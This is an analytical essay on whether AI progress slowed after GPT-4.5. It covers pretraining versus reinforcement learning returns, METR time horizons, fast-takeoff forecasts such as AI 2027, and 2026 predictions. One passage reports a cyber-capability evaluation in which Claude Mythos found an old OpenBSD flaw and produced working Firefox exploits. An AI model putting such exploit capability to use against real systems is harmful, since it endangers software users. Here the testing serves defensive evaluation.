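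Reinforcement learning was also cheap at first. Epoch AI estimates that until 2024 developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They could triple post-training at little extra cost and gain at least as much as they would from tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Karpathy says the new reinforcement learning method gave so much capability per dollar that it took up compute originally meant for pretraining.

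### Lee's verdict on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The following week, Lee wrote in Understanding AI that it was the most capable model he had ever used, but not the dramatic breakthrough people expected from the name. He thought OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that could meet those expectations, so it used the name to relaunch ChatGPT as a simpler product. Users had complained about having to choose between many models, and GPT-5 combined several in one system. Nathan Lambert called the release "phenomenal", while Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

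Lee thought OpenAI should probably have given the name to o1, which had been a dramatic improvement. Its successor, o3, had taken the method further. But Lee had seen no other big jump in the previous six months, and he suggested that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns too, "though it's hard to know for certain".

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so the disappointment over GPT-5 was not direct evidence about pretraining. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, took the choice to use less compute as some sign that OpenAI considered the returns from more pretraining weak compared with those from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI largely agrees, but adds that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and that applying the new post-training to a model of GPT-4.5's size would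 have taken too long.

### Had reasoning models stalled by August?

The research organisation METR offers one way to check Lee's suspicion. It measures how long programming tasks take skilled people, then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Garrison Lovely listed time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon grew about 33-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lovely conceded that this looked like a relative slowdown, but the second increase took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first. The horizon therefore doubled slightly faster in the later period, about every 6.1 months compared with 6.7 in the earlier one.

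Greenblatt's figures for shorter periods also show an acceleration. He found that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to August. But he thought the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, with progress since then closer to the old rate. *tdko's Shortform* gives o3's time horizon as an hour and 32 minutes. Going from there to GPT-5's figure in a little under four months implies a doubling time of roughly 200 days, which is consistent with Greenblatt's explanation. When METR's measure is set to an 80% success rate, the horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25 between the two models.

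Lee therefore had some grounds for sensing a lull, though his "six months" is accurate only if one dates o3 from December 2024, when OpenAI announced its results, rather than from its release. Returning to the historical rate is also different from stalling. The lull was over by the end of the year, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months. In SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel likewise found that more compute for reinforcement learning was still producing major gains.

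However, METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. A model's progress on them may be weak evidence of progress at running a business or writing a good essay.

### What the gains cost

Time horizons also don't measure how much compute developers needed for each doubling. Toby Ord looks at compute in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, where he describes how OpenAI multiplied pretraining compute by a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then by only another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, and in October 2025 Ord estimated how well it scales.

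Ord started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One showed scores on a mathematics competition rising as the model used more compute on each answer, and the other as it received more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and a later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this. Ord combined these results with earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in compute per answer. He concluded that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times more of it.

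Companies could afford such a poor rate while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that it had reached that point with Grok 4. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind and that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over.

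This is the best support for Lee's suspicion, but the returns diminished because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning took more compute than the last. The gain from each increase held steady at about 16 points on OpenAI's charts. Ord's factor of a million is also very rough, because he had to read the slopes off charts that covered one mathematics test and had no numbers on the compute axis.

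Epoch AI was worried about the same limit. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but thought they could not keep that up for much more than a year. If they expanded at that rate in 2025, each doubling of the time horizon took very roughly ten times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger training runs overall, and tmychow expected them to return to pretraining in particular, because a more capable base model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer.

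Ord was also concerned about the cost of running the models. He found that much of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. Wiblin accepted a similar argument in January 2026 and suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come this way. By July he had largely retracted it. Redwood Research had analyzed METR's tasks and found that as models took on longer tasks, the cost of a success stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. Chains of thought had grown mainly because the tasks were longer. Wiblin cautions that this is one analysis of one benchmark. It also covers only the cost of running the models, not the cost of the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

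## What Lee concluded about forecasts of rapid progress, and what followed

In April 2025, between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, a group of researchers and writers published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI transforms the world within three years. On 1 May, in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) wrote that, as long-time readers might expect, he "did not find these predictions convincing." The article's subtitle was "We're not going to get a 'fast takeoff' in 2027." A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability within months or a few years.

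Instead of writing a full rebuttal, Lee recommended three articles, but the public part of the post ends before naming them or giving his reasons. Two months earlier, he had written that GPT-4.5 showed the limits of pretrained models. A natural inference is that superhuman AI should take longer to arrive if bigger models bring smaller gains. Lee may have thought so, but he does not say it in the public text. The inference is a much stronger objection to some forecasts than to others.

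### What the forecasts depend on

Lee's argument works best against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays predicted a fast takeoff in 2027. Aschenbrenner argued that an increase in compute and efficiency similar to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would bring a similar jump in ability by 2027. GPT-4.5 was an early test of the compute part of this argument, and its gain was modest for the price. But Aschenbrenner also included better algorithms and better ways of using a model in his forecast, and reasoning models are arguably examples of these.

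AI 2027 describes a different route to rapid progress, in which a leading American company builds AI that programs better than its best engineers, uses it to speed up AI research, and has systems far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, revisited the forecast in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The interview treats the growth of time horizons, the growth of effective compute, and the step from superhuman coders to superintelligence as separate questions. Disappointing results from pretraining bear directly on the growth of effective compute, but only indirectly on the other two.

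One of the interview's topics is when time horizons "go infinite", which sounds stranger than it is. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

After 50 months the model could handle a task of any length. If every doubling takes five months, the model never reaches that point. Such a forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up, and AI that helps with AI research is one reason they might.

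Faster research can also outweigh poor returns to compute. Toby Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months, but it would take only two and a half months if AI made research ten times faster. If each tenfold gain is worth only half as much to users as people had hoped, developers need two of them. The wait then doubles to 50 months without the faster research and to five months with it, which is still fast.

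The weak point of AI 2027 is therefore the assumption that research can speed up so much. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant programming would only double the team's pace, unless AI also took over the other half of the work. Nathan Lambert, who had discussed the end of easy pretraining with Lee in 2024, accepts that AI is changing how researchers work but argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this will not bring a fast takeoff.

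In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord worked on the mathematics of the feedback loop. He found that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where ability would become infinite at a fixed date, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. One reason is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop. If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of generations fit into 24 months. But if training and testing a model always takes at least three months, every generation after the third takes three months, and an unlimited number no longer fit into a finite time. Progress could still be extremely quick, because, as Ord points out, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote.

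This supports Lee's conclusion better than disappointing pretraining results do, though the two are related. Large training runs take months, so if each generation needs a much larger run than the last, the loop can't run very quickly.

### Seventeen predictions for 2026

Lee posted at a time of excitement. Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts of short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and that in the second half of the year people's estimates became longer than they had been before. By the end of December more people shared Lee's view, and he put numbers on it in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, which contains nine forecasts by him and his colleague Kai Williams and eight by outside contributors. The introduction gave the newsletter's view that a fast takeoff was not close, but that models would keep improving and the economy would take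 a while to feel the full effect.

Many of the predictions concern robotaxis, lawsuits, politics and video apps. These five bear on the pace of AI:

| Prediction for 2026 | Forecaster | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five big technology companies will spend more than $500 billion on capital investment | Lee | 75% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic will both meet their revenue goals ($30 billion and $15 billion) | Lee | 80% |
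| US real GDP will grow by less than 3.5% | Lee | 90% |
| The context windows of leading models will stay around one million tokens | Williams | 80% |
| AI models will be able to complete 20-hour software tasks | Williams | 55% |

Williams wrote in Lee's newsletter that pretraining and post-training had both shown diminishing returns. He still expected the faster recent trend in models' time horizons to continue, because companies would have much more compute and coding agents were starting to speed up AI development.

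The 55% makes sense given the trend in METR's measurements. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours, so 20 hours was about two doublings away. At the recent rate of one doubling every five months, models would reach 20 hours around October 2026. At the older rate of one every seven months, they would reach it a few weeks after the end of the year.

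Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee's *AI Summer* podcast on 2 March that the two most recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, had come close to saturating METR's tasks. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a test, researchers can't use the test to measure how much longer a task the model could handle. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so Williams's 20 hours now looks cautious, but an exact time horizon is less meaningful than it was a year ago.

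Williams based his forecast about context windows, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, partly on Lee's work on how much computation attention requires. Windows had grown from 8,192 tokens at ChatGPT's launch to two million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, then stopped growing. Google's largest window shrank back to one million, and GPT-5.2's, at 400,000, was smaller than GPT-4.1's. By the end of 2025, this part of Lee's 2023 guess had held up best. The leading models had become much more capable without larger windows, which suggests that the difficulty of handling long inputs held them back less than he had feared.

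### A growth forecast as a test of takeoff

Lee designed the GDP prediction as a check on the AI 2027 scenario, which has GDP "ballooning" by the 2027 holiday season. He reasoned that if this was nearly right, signs should appear by the end of 2026. He predicted that real GDP in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5% above its level a year earlier. He expected data centre construction to add only a fraction of 1%, too little to push growth out of its normal range.

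But the prediction is a weak test of AI 2027. As Lee noted, annual growth had passed 3.5% in the last decade only during the recovery from Covid, so nearly everyone would have predicted what he did. In the scenario, the first dramatic effects also occur inside an AI company, well before the wider economy changes. Suppose someone gives AI 2027 a 20% chance of being roughly right, and puts the chance of growth staying below 3.5% in 2026 at 80% if the scenario is roughly right and 95% if it isn't. Low growth should then lower the 20% only to about 17%.

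AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy, from a very small base. *AI #150: While Claude Codes* reports Lee's remark that OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion was a rounding error in a $30 trillion economy. That is about 0.04%. By early April 2026 Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, up from $14 billion in mid-February but still only 0.1% of GDP. Nine more months at that rate would bring in $22.5 billion, well over the $15 billion goal in Lee's prediction.

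Slow adoption is part of the explanation. Dean Ball, Lee's former co-host, who now works at OpenAI, wrote in autumn 2026 that he still occasionally came across Fortune 100 companies that had not adopted coding agents at all. This supports Lee's view that the economic effects would lag. It also means GDP is a poor measure of what the models can do.

### Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos

Two models released since Lee's verdict on GPT-5 have reopened the question of whether scaling up pretraining has hit diminishing returns. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed its gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He wrote on X that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, and rejected the popular belief that scaling was over. But pretraining can improve through better data or methods as well as more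 compute, and Google did not publish how much compute it had used.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is stronger evidence. A leaked draft of the announcement called it "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to run. Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Kai Williams reported in Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* that Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack less than 1% of the time and Mythos 72% of the time. That is a huge difference between two consecutive models, though it overstates the danger to real users, because the test left out Firefox's other defences and most of the successes relied on the same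 two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed.

Before Mythos was released, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI #162: Visions of Mythos*, thought it probably came from a larger pretraining run with similar post-training. He added that it was not obvious how much extra pretraining would help, and that "we're about to find out". Ryan Greenblatt expected bigger or better pretraining to explain a substantial part of Mythos's leap. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes his guess that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ operations to train the model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that it has perhaps 10 trillion parameters, compared with 3 trillion for Opus 4. Both figures are speculative and based on what chips Anthropic had.

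If Greenblatt is right, Mythos had nearly 50 times GPT-4's training compute and about five times GPT-4.5's. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from GPT-4 to Mythos is nine tenths of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If all the compute went to pretraining, Mythos's prediction error should be about 18% lower than GPT-4's under the 2020 formula. Josh You had not expected a pretraining run of this size until 2027.

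Anthropic puts more emphasis on research advances. To find out whether AI had sped up its own research, the company interviewed the people behind the advances that had produced the jump. It concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. Both research advances and a larger training run could have contributed to the jump, and nobody outside the company can say how much each did.

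Mythos is still hard to reconcile with Lee's November 2024 expectation that labs would keep getting disappointing results as they scaled up transformers. GPT-4.5 had also been large and expensive, but OpenAI released it without the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning. That training works better on a stronger base model, so a company that applies it to a larger model may get more from the extra size. The gains in usefulness from more pretraining may therefore have been larger than they looked in early 2025.

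Lee's own test from December 2024 leads to a similar conclusion. He had argued that somebody would pay a dramatically higher price for a big model if it was dramatically better. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos, five times the price of Opus 4.6 and close to the $150 that OpenAI had asked for GPT-4.5. The test is imperfect because Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations and donated $100 million in credits to help them secure their software. Williams also reports that testers found Mythos too slow for back-and-forth work and valued it most for tasks they could leave running for hours. But he thought Anthropic probably lacked the compute to serve everyone who would want it. Lee had considered a lack of compute as one explanation for the missing Opus 3.5 and found it insufficient.

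### A year of faster progress

The gains continued after Mythos. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three turning points in the abilities of models and coding agents, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, in the year to November 2026. That month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

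Mathematics, like programming, suits reinforcement learning unusually well, so these results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. They also don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining. But "the modest pace of AI progress", a phrase from the title of Lee's May 2025 post, no longer fairly describes what models can do. His December view, that models are improving rapidly but the economic effects will take longer to arrive, describes 2026 much better.

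Anthropic's statements also moved towards the mechanism in AI 2027. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to letting agents write entire files. Of the essay's three possible futures, Anthropic judged the middle one most likely, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In that future, AI keeps speeding up software engineering while humans stay in control of research. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration and had an unreleased model that appeared stronger than Mythos.

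By November the language was stronger. Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company gives US regulators and investors before it sells shares to the public. A revised version, quoted in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies use these filings to warn of anything that might go wrong, so this is not a forecast, nor a claim that Anthropic had already met the definition. A company can also speed up its research a great deal without starting a runaway feedback loop, for the reasons Lambert and Ord give. Even so, the statement is direct evidence on the assumption that matters most to AI 2027, and it counts against the confidence Lee expressed in May 2025. His claim was about 2027, so it is too early to judge.

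Lee has discussed these developments in 2026, mostly in conversation. On *AI Summer* in April, he and Williams interviewed Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argued that Mythos fits a familiar pattern. Automated bug-finding tools had caused similar alarm decades earlier, he said, but ended up helping defenders more than attackers. In May, Wright and Lee discussed Mythos, METR's curve and whether AI is a normal technology in *Is the AI Takeoff Starting?* (2026). A partial search found no 2026 post in which Lee revises his view of pretraining or of a fast takeoff, though he may have written one.
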